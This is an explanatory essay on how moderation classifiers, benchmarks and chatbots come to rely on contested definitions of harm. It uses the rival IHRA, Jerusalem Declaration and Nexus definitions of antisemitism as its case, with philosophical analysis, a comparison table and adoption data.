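# How AI systems should behave when the boundaries of a harm category are politically contested

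## What makes a harm category contested, and where AI systems depend on one

Anyone who builds an AI system to recognise, refuse, label or discuss a kind of harm has to decide what counts as that harm, or leave others to decide. For some harms, hardly anyone notices this decision because people who know the subject agree on nearly every case. But people who agree that antisemitism is a serious wrong still disagree, often along political lines, about what counts as antisemitic, above all when the speech concerns Israel.

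A post might say only, "The existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavor." In 2016 the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted a working definition of antisemitism with eleven examples. One of them gives this claim as a way of denying Jews their right to self-determination (IHRA, 2016). *The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* (Anziska, Assmann, Confino and colleagues, 2021) is a scholars' alternative with fifteen guidelines. Under its guidelines, opposing Zionism as a form of nationalism is, "on the face of it", not antisemitic. Both texts leave room for context. The IHRA examples "could" be antisemitic, "taking into account the overall context", and a speaker's record of hating Jews would change the verdict under either text. But given only the sentence, a careful reader will lean towards judging it antisemitic under the IHRA definition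 and not antisemitic under the Jerusalem Declaration.

A user may paste that sentence into a chatbot and ask whether it is antisemitic, and the chatbot can explain that definitions differ. A moderation filter has much less room to do this. It has to leave the post up, take it down, or pass it to a human moderator, who then has to keep or delete it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an answer key, which researchers use to score systems. If the sentence is one of the items, the researchers building the benchmark can pick a side or drop it, but dropping it is also a choice about what the test covers.

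### Four sources of disagreement

People may disagree about whether something is antisemitic for different reasons, several of which have nothing to do with the politics of defining the term.

People sometimes disagree about whether an act fits a harm category because they lack facts. Under the IHRA text, a crime is antisemitic when the attacker selects the target because it is, or seems to be, Jewish. If someone throws a brick through the window of a Jewish-owned shop, two detectives may disagree about whether the crime was antisemitic only because neither knows why the attacker picked that shop. Messages on the attacker's phone could settle the question.

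Sometimes the word or the rule is vague. The Jerusalem Declaration warns that "grossly exaggerating" Israel's influence can be a coded attack on Jews, but it doesn't define how large an exaggeration must be to count as gross. Two moderators who agree on all the facts and values could still disagree about a borderline case, as they might about whether a man of five foot eleven is tall. An agreed cut-off would settle the disagreement, and neither moderator would much mind where it was set.

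The text itself can also be ambiguous. For example, a reader might comment "They own all the media now" under a news story about two firms that have bought up a country's newspapers. "They" may mean the firms, or it may mean Jews, in which case the comment repeats an old conspiracy myth. People who disagree about this comment agree on how to judge each meaning but disagree about which one the commenter intended.

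The sentence about the racist endeavor is different because its meaning is clear. Even if everyone knew the speaker and accepted that he bore no ill will towards individual Jews, one camp would still hold that "antisemitic" should cover denying that Jews may have a state, and the other would hold that it should not. Only this kind of disagreement, over what the word should cover, makes a harm category contested.

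Real cases mix these sources, and vagueness in particular can turn into conflict. If posts are deleted for "gross" exaggeration, people who fear censorship will want a high cut-off and people who fear incitement will want a low one. The distinction between vagueness and conflict still matters because the remedies differ. Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025) reviewed 46 publications on the automatic detection of hate speech in *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification*. They note that a reasonably precise definition can reduce differences between the people who label the data, because it leaves them less to interpret. This helps with vagueness, but when a category is contested, people will mostly argue about the definition instead of the post.

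Other terms besides antisemitism are contested. Bäumler and colleagues call hate speech a contested concept and report that researchers disagree over whether it can target any group or only protected groups, meaning minorities. UCLA's *Contested Glossary* gives several definitions for many of the main terms about hate and prejudice.

### Gallie's conditions

The best-known philosophical account of such disputes began as a lecture in London. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, compared two arguments about a picture. People who argue over whether it is in oils or tempera agree on what those words mean. People who argue over whether it is a work of art do not. Gallie thought that for some concepts, art and democracy among them, argument of that second sort never ends and yet rests on "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence". His model was an imaginary sort of skittles in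 which nobody keeps score. The title of champions goes to whoever plays best; one team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters call their own side the champions. From this he drew seven conditions:

1. The concept is appraisive: it credits some valued achievement.
2. The achievement is internally complex, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can describe its worth in rival ways, by ranking its parts differently.
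4. The achievement is open: changing circumstances can modify it in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the concept, has some appreciation of their criteria, and uses the concept "both aggressively and defensively".
6. All parties trace the concept back to an exemplar whose authority they accept.
7. It is at least plausible that continuing competition between the parties sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as anything could.

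The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. Gallie added the other two to address the worry that people in the dispute are merely using one word for several different things.

His own examples were art, democracy, social justice and religious adherence. Antisemitism fits some of his criteria better than others. It is complex, since it includes hatred, stereotype, conspiracy myth, exclusion from jobs and attacks on synagogues, and people rank these elements differently. The core sentence of the IHRA definition describes "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews", and the Jerusalem Declaration counts seven of the definition's eleven examples as concerning Israel. The declaration's own core sentence starts from "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews". The concept is also open to new forms. The declaration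 had to cover myths about Covid-19, and it concedes that no document can anticipate every future form.

Each side plainly defends its own definition against the other's. The Jerusalem Declaration presents itself as a response to the IHRA definition, and Nelson, in a long critique, rejected the declaration as too narrow. It is less clear whether the two sides appreciate each other's criteria, as Gallie required. The sociologist Peter Ullrich complains in *Defending the JDA* that the debate focuses on what the definitions stand for politically and pays too little attention to how they differ. The two texts do share an exemplar of a kind, since both invoke the 2000 Stockholm declaration on the Holocaust and count denial of the Nazi genocide as antisemitic.

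The first difficulty is that Gallie required a concept that credits an achievement, whereas "antisemitic" condemns. This seems repairable. His reason for the requirement was that nobody has grounds to prefer one of several logically equivalent descriptions of bare facts, but the choice can matter a good deal in moral or aesthetic persuasion. It matters just as much when people persuade one another to condemn. Ullrich makes a related point when he calls antisemitism a "thick concept", one in which nobody can separate the description from the evaluation.

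The condition about competition is harder to adapt, because nobody wants to sustain or develop antisemitism. A charitable substitute would be that competition between definitions improves people's understanding of the wrong. But the Jerusalem Declaration says that the IHRA definition has caused confusion and so weakened the fight against antisemitism, and Nelson argues that the declaration accommodates what he and others call the new antisemitism. Gallie had the same doubt about democracy, suspecting that rival uses of the term were more likely to increase conflict than to improve anything.

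Antisemitism is not an essentially contested concept in Gallie's full sense, and his argument gives no reason to think that its boundary must stay in dispute forever. It is contested in a weaker sense, because informed people currently dispute the boundary for reasons of value and have arguments for their positions. This does not make the boundary a matter of taste, and one can believe that there is a right answer while admitting that the other side is not yet persuaded of it. *Contemporary Struggles over Defining Antisemitism* contrasts gold, which anyone can define by its atomic number, with antisemitism, "a complex and contested social phenomenon", but also describes antisemitism as objective and external to what individuals feel.

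### One concept, rival conceptions

Gallie answers the worry about different games by distinguishing a concept from the conceptions people have of it. The supporters share the concept of championship because every team learned the game by imitating the same model team, but they hold different conceptions of it because they weigh the features of that team's play differently. Similarly, people who apply the IHRA definition and people who apply the Jerusalem Declaration share a concept of antisemitism, and each text sets out one conception of it, a detailed account of what counts as antisemitism. *A General Framework for Defining Antisemitism* (Dayan, 2026) reviews four such accounts, including the Nexus Document, a liberal attempt at a middle course.

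The overlap between the two texts is the best evidence that they are about the same thing. Both the IHRA definition and the Jerusalem Declaration count these as antisemitic: denying the Holocaust, spreading the myth that Jews secretly control governments and the media, applying classic anti-Jewish imagery to Israel, claiming that Jews as a group put Israel before the country they live in, and holding Jews collectively responsible for what Israel does. Three of these five concern Israel, so the two camps agree on a good deal even about Israel.

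A core case is an example that every serious definition includes, and a disputed case is one that only some of them include. The racist-endeavor sentence is disputed, and so is criticism that holds Israel to a double standard, which the IHRA text lists but the Jerusalem Declaration does not count as antisemitic "in and of itself". Adding a definition can shrink the core but never enlarge it, so its size depends on which definitions one takes seriously, and people can argue about that too.

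### Is the dispute only about a word?

A sceptic might reply that the two camps agree on the facts and differ only in how they label them. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to check this in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of a term in it and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. In his opening example, taken from William James, a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people dispute whether the man goes round the squirrel. Everyone knows how both of them moved, so the dispute ends once somebody separates two meanings of "go round".

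The test is to bar the disputed term and its undisputed synonyms, then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about. That sentence must be part of the original dispute, roughly in the sense that agreeing on it either way would lead the parties to agree on the original. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If there isn't, the dispute was verbal, unless the term is so basic that the parties can't state their disagreement without it. For example, people arguing about whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer still disagree about what he did with a knife when the word "murderer" is barred, but when "planet" is barred from the argument about Pluto, it is hard to find any remaining disagreement.

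If people arguing about the racist-endeavor sentence could not use "antisemitic" or its synonyms, some pairs would still disagree, for example over whether those who say it are mostly hostile to Jews, or whether it denies Jews something that other peoples enjoy. Their dispute is therefore not only verbal. Other pairs would find that they agree on all of this and had differed only over the word. Chalmers stresses that the same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair and a substantive dispute between another, which is a reason not to dismiss the whole controversy as semantics.

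The words do cause some of the trouble. In *Does Anti-Zionism=Antisemitism?*, the law professor David Schraub says it is not entirely clear what the relevant words in his title question mean. Chalmers suggests using subscripts in such cases. "Antisemitic₁" could stand for whatever the IHRA definition covers, and "antisemitic₂" for whatever the Jerusalem Declaration covers. Both camps can then accept that the sentence is antisemitic₁ but not antisemitic₂. They may well still disagree about whether a university should punish speech that is only antisemitic₁.

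Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that speakers can mean different things by a word and still genuinely disagree, because each is pressing for a particular way of using it. They call this metalinguistic negotiation. In their example, two cooks, Oscar and Callie, taste the same chili. Oscar calls it spicy and Callie denies it, although they agree on how it tastes. The label matters because cooks who agree that a dish is spicy tend to stop adding spice. Oscar thinks they should use "spicy" so that it applies to this chili, and Callie thinks they should not. Nobody can rationally act on both views, so Plunkett and Sundell count the conflict as a real disagreement, whatever each cook means by the word.

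The same thing happens on a larger scale when law, money or the removal of speech depends on a word. Suppose a platform deletes antisemitic posts, or a funder withdraws grants from groups that publish them. Two people might agree on everything about the speaker and the effects of a post and still fight over the label, because whether the post stays up depends on it. The IHRA text is explicitly not legally binding, but Ullrich, who defends the rival text, writes that the IHRA text is now used as a sanctioning tool with quasi-legal status.

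Such a dispute still strictly counts as verbal under Chalmers's test. He sets aside any remaining disagreement that bears on the original dispute only through a view about how to use the word, and "should this post stay up?" often bears on it in just that way. But he grants that a dispute can be verbal without being merely verbal. He mentions "murder" and "marriage", where a legal outcome depends on which cases the word covers, and "torture" and "terrorism", which keep their political force even after their different senses are distinguished. The parties to a dispute over a post can't drop the word "antisemitic", as they could in a seminar, while the platform's rule contains it.

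Marques disputes the negotiation account in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, arguing that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine disputes about values. The objection has some force here, since many people who call the sentence antisemitic think they are stating a fact about it and would be surprised to learn that they were negotiating how to use the word. But the objection matters less for the design of an AI system, because a rule that attaches consequences to the word makes the choice of definition a choice about what happens to people's speech, whether the dispute is wholly or only partly about the word's use.

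### Where a definition enters an AI system

Much automatic moderation relies on classifiers, programs that assign a text to a category, often by giving each label a score between 0 and 1. A classifier commonly learns from examples labelled by annotators, who are people or models standing in for them. Annotators apply the definition in their instructions and, where the instructions lack detail, their own ideas. Suppose that 1,000 training posts include 50 like the racist-endeavor sentence. Annotators who follow the IHRA definition will mark most of the 50 as antisemitic, while those who follow the Jerusalem Declaration will mark few. Two classifiers trained on the results will then tend to disagree on similar posts, though their builders may advertise both as detectors of antisemitism. Bäumler and colleagues found that definitions differ across the 28 hate speech datasets they compared, so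 the same label can have different meanings, which makes it harder to compare models.

A definition also loses some of its content when it is turned into labels. Bäumler and colleagues point out that a classifier works on the content and form of a text, which often don't show what the speaker intended. Yet the Jerusalem Declaration names intention, a pattern of speech over time and even the speaker's identity as context that can matter, and the IHRA definition refers to "overall context". A classifier that receives only the post cannot apply either definition as written. It applies a version that somebody has reduced to fit the data. Turning a definition into labels, rules or test items is called operationalisation, and people can disagree about how to do it even when they share the definition.

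Developers also write rules about what their systems should refuse or remove. A rule such as "do not produce antisemitic content" looks neutral but leaves whoever applies it to decide what counts as antisemitic. Social media companies have long relied on rules like this. Bäumler and colleagues report that these companies often define hate speech vaguely, which gives them flexibility in dealing with unwanted speech.

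The definition can instead go into the prompt, the text a model receives when someone uses it. A policy-conditioned classifier takes both the written definition and the post as input, so an operator can change the definition by editing a few paragraphs, without retraining the model. This works only if the model follows the written definition rather than patterns from its training.

A benchmark's answer key determines which definition of a harm the benchmark uses. If a test had 80 core cases and 20 disputed ones, and its key followed the IHRA definition and marked all 100 as antisemitic, a filter that applied the Jerusalem Declaration without a single mistake would score 80 per cent. Readers could not tell from the score alone that the filter lost the other 20 points because of a difference in definition. *Defining antisemitism*, a paper that favours the Jerusalem Declaration, distinguishes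 between reporting what a word means, stipulating a meaning for some purpose, and advocating one. The definition in this imaginary test is stipulated, but readers are likely to take the results as a report of how well systems detect antisemitism. This raises the question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure.

AI systems also rely on definitions when they answer users. People who ask a chatbot whether a sentence is antisemitic seldom supply a definition, so the reply depends on the model's default. That default can emerge from the training texts and from the preferences of the people who rated the model's earlier answers, without anyone choosing it. Dayan calls the IHRA definition the most widely accepted in the Western world, and Ullrich reports that institutions have hardly adopted the Jerusalem Declaration. The training texts may well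 lean towards the IHRA definition, but that is a guess until someone tests a model. The default also applies when the word "antisemitic" never appears. A chatbot that declines to help with an essay defending the racist-endeavor sentence, and gives no reason, may have applied a definition too, and the user has no way to find out which one.

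## The rival definitions of antisemitism

Anyone putting a written definition of antisemitism into a prompt, rulebook or answer key will probably start from one of three texts: the IHRA definition, the Jerusalem Declaration or the Nexus Document. All three are short enough to paste whole into a prompt. Their drafters all wanted to fight antisemitism but wrote for different purposes, and much of the dispute is about governments and universities using a text for a purpose its drafter did not intend.

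### The IHRA definition

The oldest of the rival definitions began as a way to make figures on antisemitic incidents comparable across Europe. The European Monitoring Centre on Racism and Xenophobia, an EU body, wanted agencies to record the incidents in the same way. *What is the IHRA antisemitism definition, and why is it contested?* (2026), an explainer from the National Secular Lobby, an Australian campaign group, says that Kenneth Stern drafted the text for the centre in 2004 and 2005, when he was a specialist on antisemitism at the American Jewish Committee (AJC). AJC's *The IHRA Working Definition* (2020) names a wider group of drafters, including other Jewish experts and the centre's leadership. The centre issued the text in early 2005 for monitors and law enforcement. The US State Department soon used it in its international reports on antisemitism, and British police trainers added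 it to cadet materials.

Some of its content seems to come from Natan Sharansky, a former Soviet dissident who later chaired the executive of the Jewish Agency. In 2004 he proposed three tests for telling antisemitism from criticism of Israel. As Dayan sets them out, speech about Israel is antisemitic if it meets any one of them:

- delegitimisation, which denies the Jewish people's right to self-determination;
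- demonisation, which portrays Israel and its citizens as inhuman or monstrous;
- double standards, which judge Israel by different standards from other states.

Double standards and delegitimisation reappear almost unchanged among the IHRA examples. Demonisation of Israel has no example of its own, though the examples on Nazi comparisons and classic antisemitic imagery cover two common forms of it.

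On 26 May 2016, the IHRA's plenary in Bucharest adopted a version of the text that the Antisemitism Policy Trust, a British charity, describes as near-identical to the 2005 one, with small passages around the examples reworded and moved. The IHRA already had a working definition of Holocaust denial from 2013, and it presents the antisemitism definition as a similar tool, meant to give experts, governments and civil society a common starting point.

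The core sentence of the IHRA definition refers to "a certain perception of Jews" without specifying the perception. A second sentence lists possible targets, which are Jewish or non-Jewish people, their property, and Jewish institutions. Most of the definition's content therefore comes from the eleven examples, which IHRA introduced as illustrations to guide its own work. In a short passage just before the examples, IHRA states that antisemitism may target Israel "conceived as a Jewish collectivity", but exempts criticism similar to that leveled at any other country. Sources disagree on how many of the examples concern Israel. The Jerusalem Declaration counts seven, while Dayan counts six, leaving out the one about accusing Jews or Israel of inventing or exaggerating the Holocaust.

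### The Jerusalem Declaration and the Nexus Document

The Van Leer Jerusalem Institute convened scholars of Holocaust history, Jewish studies and Middle East studies, who met in online workshops from June 2020 and launched the Jerusalem Declaration on 25 March 2021. It had 210 signatories at launch and has since gained enough to pass 400. The scholars wanted to strengthen the fight against antisemitism and to protect open debate about the future of Israel and Palestine. They offer the declaration as a substitute for the IHRA definition, or as an aid to interpreting it for institutions that have already adopted it.

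The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism defines antisemitism as discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews, or against "Jewish institutions as Jewish". The first five of its fifteen guidelines are general. The next five give examples about Israel and Palestine that are antisemitic "on the face of it", and the last five give examples that are not. Like the IHRA definition, the declaration is not legally binding, but it goes further and says it should not be codified into law or made part of a hate speech code. It does allow its use to support anti-discrimination law, within the limits that protect free expression.

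The third text, *The Nexus Document*, comes from the Nexus Task Force, an American group that was based at the University of Southern California in 2020 and is now affiliated with Bard College. Fourteen of its members published a longer analysis, *Nexus White Paper* (Back, Beller and colleagues, 2020), in November 2020. The task force drew the document from that paper in February 2021 and updated it in June 2024. *The Nexus Document* is meant for policymakers and community leaders who have to judge speech about Israel.

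The Nexus definition is in one respect the widest of the three, because it covers "anti-Jewish beliefs, attitudes, actions or systemic conditions". A hiring rule that kept observant Jews out of a profession could count as antisemitic even if nobody who wrote it disliked Jews. The definition is accompanied by nine points on what is antisemitic and five on what is not. The Nexus Task Force's *A Campus Guide To Identifying Antisemitism In A Time Of Perplexity* (2024) rejects any use of the definition as a legal standard, because writing it into law could suppress speech.

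### Eight statements under three texts

The table applies each text to eight statements. Numbers in the IHRA column refer to the IHRA definition's examples, counted from the top because the original uses only bullet points. In the Nexus column, A stands for the list of what is antisemitic and N for the list of what is not. Each entry is a presumption about the statement without context, because the texts leave room for context.

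| Statement | IHRA definition | Jerusalem Declaration | Nexus Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jews control the banks." | Antisemitic (example 2) | Antisemitic (guideline 2) | Antisemitic (core definition; A3 covers the same myth about Israel) |
| "Jews everywhere are to blame for what Israel does." | Antisemitic (example 11) | Antisemitic (guideline 7) | Antisemitic (A3, A4) |
| "Jews in this country put Israel first." | Antisemitic (example 6) | Antisemitic (guideline 9) | Antisemitic (A3) |
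| "The existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavor." | Antisemitic (example 7) | Not antisemitic on its face (guidelines 12, 13) | Silent on the sentence; the reason behind it decides (A7, A8; N3, N4) |
| "Israel is doing what the Nazis did." | Antisemitic (example 10) | Silent on Nazi comparisons; context decides (guidelines 4, 13, 15) | Silent on Nazi comparisons; context decides (A3, N3) |
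| "Israel must meet a standard that we set for no other democracy." | Antisemitic (example 8) | Not antisemitic in itself (guideline 15) | Antisemitic if the only reason is that Israel is a Jewish state (A9); otherwise no proof of it (N5) |
| "Boycott Israel." | Silent on boycotts; context decides (example 8 might apply) | Not antisemitic in itself (guideline 14) | Not antisemitic as such (N1) |
| "I oppose Zionism." | Silent on the word "Zionism"; context decides (example 7 might apply) | Not antisemitic on its face (guideline 12) | Not antisemitic as such (N1, N4) |

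The first three statements are core cases, and two of them mention Israel. One could add attacks on people because they are Jewish, which all three texts cover, and Holocaust denial. The Nexus Document doesn't mention denial, but its core definition covers it on any ordinary reading, because deniers accuse Jews of a huge fraud.

The five remaining statements are all about Israel or Zionism, but the texts contradict each other less often than their supporters do. The texts directly conflict on only two of them, the racist-endeavor sentence and double standards, which one text lists as antisemitic and another lists as not antisemitic. Each of the other three is disputed because one text classifies it and another doesn't mention it. For instance, the IHRA definition doesn't mention boycotts, so it is a mistake to say that they are antisemitic "under the IHRA definition". Some of its supporters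 believe that they are, and could argue that boycotting only Israel applies a double standard, but others could call a boycott ordinary criticism.

Two careful readers of the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism could disagree about whether a placard comparing Israel to Nazi Germany is antisemitic. The declaration's guideline 13 permits comparing Israel with "other historical cases, including settler-colonialism or apartheid", and a reader might well count Nazi Germany among those cases. But guideline 4 warns that portraying Israel as "the ultimate evil" can be a coded attack on Jews, and for many people the Nazis are the ultimate evil.

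The middle text, the Nexus Document, causes similar trouble. Dayan summarises it as treating double standards and the denial of sovereign self-determination as antisemitic, but leaves out the conditions. The Forward's *New antisemitism definition does not include most criticism of Israel or Zionism* describes those conditions as the main difference from the IHRA text. Under Nexus, holding Israel to a different standard is antisemitic when someone does so "solely because it is a Jewish state". An American who criticises Israel more than Sudan because Israel receives some $4 billion a year in American aid has another reason, and is not antisemitic on that ground. A developer would flag this person's posts if they worked from Dayan's summary, but not if they worked from the original.

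Some disputed cases depend on what a slogan means. Dayan reads "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free" as denying the existence of a Jewish state. Under the declaration's guideline 12, it is not antisemitic to support full equality for everyone "between the river and the sea", in one state or two, but guideline 10 condemns denying Jews in Israel the right to exist and flourish there as Jews. The slogan alone does not reveal which of these outcomes a marcher wants. Where a slogan appears can matter as much as its wording. Dayan does not count "Free Gaza" on an ordinary wall as antisemitic, but does when somebody sprays it on a synagogue. The declaration would support the same distinction, since it condemns holding Jews responsible for Israel's conduct and hostility to Jewish institutions because they are Jewish.

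The two alternatives are usually, but not always, narrower than the IHRA definition. Guideline 8 of the declaration makes it antisemitic to require people to condemn Israel publicly because they are Jewish, for example before a Jewish student can join a campus society. Point A3 of the Nexus Document makes it antisemitic to say that Jews aren't really Jewish because they are too critical of Israel or too favourable to it. Back and colleagues give the example of David Friedman, later US ambassador to Israel, who called supporters of J Street, a liberal pro-Israel lobby, "worse than Kapos", the prisoners whom the Nazis put in charge of other prisoners. None of the IHRA definition's examples matches either case, though its list is explicitly not exhaustive. So a model that switched from the IHRA definition to Nexus would flag some posts by Israel's supporters that it had previously let through,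 even if it flagged fewer posts overall.

### The argument over the IHRA definition

Supporters of the IHRA definition value it partly because it is practical. It gives people who log incidents or train police eleven examples to work from, and agencies that share those examples can compare results. Most mainstream Jewish communal bodies support it, including the Executive Council of Australian Jewry. The Antisemitism Policy Trust defends the definition clause by clause in a 2026 guide.

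They also argue that much present-day antisemitism uses anti-Zionist language, with "Zionist" as a thin cover for "Jew". This is true of some speech, but it supports the disputed examples less than it seems to. A post saying "Zionists own the banks" is antisemitic under guidelines 2 and 6 of the declaration and point A3 of Nexus as clearly as under the IHRA definition, because it repeats the old myth with "Zionists" in place of "Jews". The racist-endeavor sentence need not contain any such myth, so defending that example requires arguing that rejecting a Jewish state is itself a wrong against Jews.

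Dayan argues that most people who say they oppose ethnic nationalism do not call for dismantling any state except Israel, and certainly not their own or a future Palestinian one. If the principle were their real reason, one would expect them to apply it elsewhere. This inference has some force against a person who has strong views about Israel and none about other ethnic states. It has much less force against a Palestinian whose family lost its home in 1948, who has an obvious reason to care more about Israel than about other states. The Nexus Task Force cites this kind of experience.

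The definition's text does not make criticism of Israel antisemitic, although critics most often complain that it does. The National Secular Lobby, which shares many of the critics' worries, concedes this. Defenders point to the exemption and to the definition's allowance for context. Jillian Segal, Australia's special envoy to combat antisemitism, repeated the exemption when she released a report in October 2026, according to InDaily's *‘Orwellian’: Jewish group pushes back on envoy report* (2026).

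The exemption works well for everyday cases, such as calling an Israeli air raid a war crime, a charge people bring against many armies. It works less well for disputed cases because it protects only criticism "similar to" what other countries receive. Someone who calls Israel's founding racist may reply that people say the same about the founding of Australia or the United States. A defender of the definition may answer that hardly anyone concludes that those two countries should cease to exist. People must therefore settle much of the original disagreement before they can decide whether the exemption applies.

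Stern himself objects to how the definition is used. He still supports it for collecting data, but he opposes using it to police speech on campus and says that people have distorted it "to silence anti-Israel critics". If a monitoring agency wrongly counts a lecture as antisemitic, its annual total is off by one, but if a university makes the same mistake, somebody may lose a job or a place. Even without a mistake, a student society may cancel a debate on Zionism for fear of a complaint, although the exemption would have cleared every speaker at a hearing. The defenders' reply is therefore a good answer to a charge of antisemitism, but it does little for people who stay silent to avoid being charged.

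Stern's authorship doesn't settle how others may use the text, and counting incidents was not its only early purpose. According to AJC, the intended users included law enforcement from the start. In 2017 the European Parliament recommended the definition to help authorities identify and prosecute antisemitic attacks. But the definition only helps to classify an assault, which is a crime whatever its motive, while a lecture becomes an offence only if a rule makes it one. Stern's objection therefore holds for speech codes even if one rejects his narrower account of the text's history.

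It is harder to say how often the definition suppresses legitimate speech. *Italy approves antisemitism law as debate over criticism of Israel intensifies* (Zampano, 2026) reports Anneliese Baldaccini of Amnesty International Italy as saying that critics had pointed to cases abroad, particularly at universities. Such cases are evidence that it can happen, but estimating how much is due to the definition would require knowing how the same universities would have acted without it, since a university under political pressure could punish a speaker under a vaguer rule. *A Bad Deal*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, accepts that Jewish students have suffered threats and assaults since October 2023 but opposes responding with "a de facto hate speech code". It also blames some on the left for policing campus speech.

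### The argument over the alternatives

The declaration's main practical advantage is its list of things that are not antisemitic in themselves, because moderators need to know what to leave up as well as what to take down. The list takes up five guidelines, while the IHRA text has one sentence on the subject. The declaration's drafters also tie antisemitism to racism in general, so that people can ask the same questions about a remark about Jews as they would about any other group. In The Forward's *A new declaration aims to fight antisemitism without curtailing free speech*, the declaration's supporters argued only that people now often invoke the IHRA definition to curtail legitimate expression, and did not attack the motives behind the definition.

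Critics reply that the declaration excuses hostility to Jews that takes the form of hostility to Israel. JNS's *Yet another attempt to sanitize anti-Zionism* makes this charge against both alternatives, and NGO Monitor's *The Jerusalem Declaration’s Bogus Definition of Anti-Semitism* defends the IHRA examples on Israel as a response to a newer, anti-Zionist antisemitism with Soviet roots. Dayan states the objection most precisely, arguing that the declaration holds that supporting a future without a Jewish state is not antisemitic, even if getting there means dismantling Israel.

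In reply to such objections, the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism states that calling a view "not antisemitic" does not endorse it. It accepts that anti-Zionism can be antisemitic, and anyone judging a boycott or an attack on Zionism must still apply its general guidelines on conspiracy myths, stereotypes and coded speech. On dismantling Israel, it distinguishes the state from the Jews who live there, who hold the rights in guideline 10 whatever the state's constitution or name. Guideline 12 therefore covers support for one state with equal citizenship for all, but wanting the Jews gone violates guideline 10.

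This removes the apparent contradiction between the guidelines, but it is unlikely to satisfy a critic who believes that Jews could not live safely in the region without a Jewish state. On that view, a promise of equality would do little to protect Jews, and a campaign to end the state endangers them whatever its supporters intend. The disagreement is then partly about what would happen in a single state, which a definition of antisemitism cannot settle.

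The other main criticism of the declaration is that it is hard to apply. Kinzel and Poensgen (2024) make this case in most detail in *Zur Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism (JDA)*, a paper for RIAS, the German federation of offices that record antisemitic incidents. They find gaps and contradictions in the declaration, including unclear guidance on context and on statements equating Israel with Nazi Germany. They also find it odd that the drafters accuse the IHRA of undue emphasis on Israel when ten of the declaration's own fifteen guidelines concern Israel and Palestine. The drafters explain this focus as a response to the IHRA examples and to public demand for guidance.

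The declaration's drafters largely concede that it can be difficult to apply. They say that some cases are obvious and others call for judgement, which the guidelines are meant to help with. That is a fair answer for a teacher or a committee with time to discuss a case, but it is less help to an office that has to record thousands of incidents consistently, or to a developer writing labelling instructions. The IHRA definition has much the same problem, since it leaves "overall context" unexplained. RIAS itself uses a version of that definition that it has operationalised and specified for German conditions. Kinzel and Poensgen also quote Klaus Holz, who signed the declaration. He and Thomas Haury doubt that any simple list of criteria could reliably identify antisemitism directed at Israel, and they trace the problems of both texts to this.

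The Nexus Document's strength is that it distinguishes between people by their reasons for treating Israel differently, while the other two texts tend to group them together. StandWithUs, an American pro-Israel organisation, argues that this approach ranks motive above impact, so that people can escape criticism by saying they meant no harm. It adds that the document reflects no consensus among American Jews. Back and colleagues do not make motive a general requirement. They accept that people can behave antisemitically without prejudiced attitudes, and Nexus condemns hostility that recklessly provokes violence. But the objection is accurate on self-determination and double standards, where the document's wording makes motive decisive with phrases such as "because they are Jews". An outsider who has only the words of a post often cannot tell whether that was the motive.

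### Who uses which definition at the end of 2026

The IHRA definition has by far the most adoptions. The Combat Antisemitism Movement, which campaigns for the definition, counted 1,334 by the end of 2025, including 67 new that year (*Global Support for IHRA Antisemitism Definition Grew in 2025*).

| Adopting body | Adoptions |
|---|---|
| National governments | 47 |
| US states | 37 |
| Other non-federal government bodies | 545 |
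| Educational institutions | 386 |
| Other public organisations | 261 |
| Private organisations | 58 |

These adoptions vary widely in effect. Eighteen US states adopted the definition through legislation and 19 through executive orders or proclamations. Dayan, who wants wider adoption, reports that Germany and France made the definition official policy but that in most countries adoption remains largely declaratory. The Combat Antisemitism Movement urges governments that have adopted the definition symbolically to apply it in hate crime investigations and in civil rights enforcement at schools and universities.

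In the United States, the executive branch has done much of this without Congress, which has declined to recognise the definition. It has relied mainly on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Columbia University's *Understanding How We Incorporate the IHRA Definition of Antisemitism* traces the definition's role in discrimination law to Executive Order 13899, in which President Trump told agencies in 2019 to consider the definition when enforcing Title VI. The Biden administration reaffirmed that order, according to Jewish Journal's *The Biden Administration National Strategy to Counter Antisemitism*, an opinion piece that presents the policy as bipartisan. Eight more departments, from Agriculture to Transportation, then committed to using Title VI to protect Jews.

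Federal officials have since moved from considering the definition themselves to requiring its adoption. In July 2026, The Algemeiner's *Trump Civil Rights Office Compels Reed College to Adopt IHRA Definition* (2026) reported that the administration's civil rights office had made the Oregon college adopt it over a hate incident. Colleges that violate Title VI can lose federal funding, so the definition can have serious consequences for them even though it is non-binding by its own terms.

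Italy passed a law that refers to the IHRA definition and sets principles for the country's existing strategy against antisemitism. The Jerusalem Post's *Italy's IHRA definition faces opposition despite removal of criminal provisions* reported that the Senate passed the bill on 4 March 2026 by 105 votes to 24, with 21 abstentions. The Chamber of Deputies gave final approval on 17 November by 147 to 93, with five abstentions. Zampano reports that the law creates no new crimes or penalties because legislators removed proposals for criminal sanctions. According to Cregor's *Italy formally adopts IHRA definition of antisemitism* (2026), the law also provides for monitoring incidents, action against antisemitism online and a three-year national strategy.

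The president of the Union of Italian Jewish Communities welcomed the vote, while the co-leader of the Green-Left Alliance accused the right of using the bill to stifle criticism. Amnesty objected that the law bases all its measures on the IHRA definition. The law carries no penalties, so its effect on speech will depend on how the people who monitor incidents and write the strategy use the definition's examples. Many critics of the IHRA definition prefer the Jerusalem Declaration, but Italy has not adopted it.

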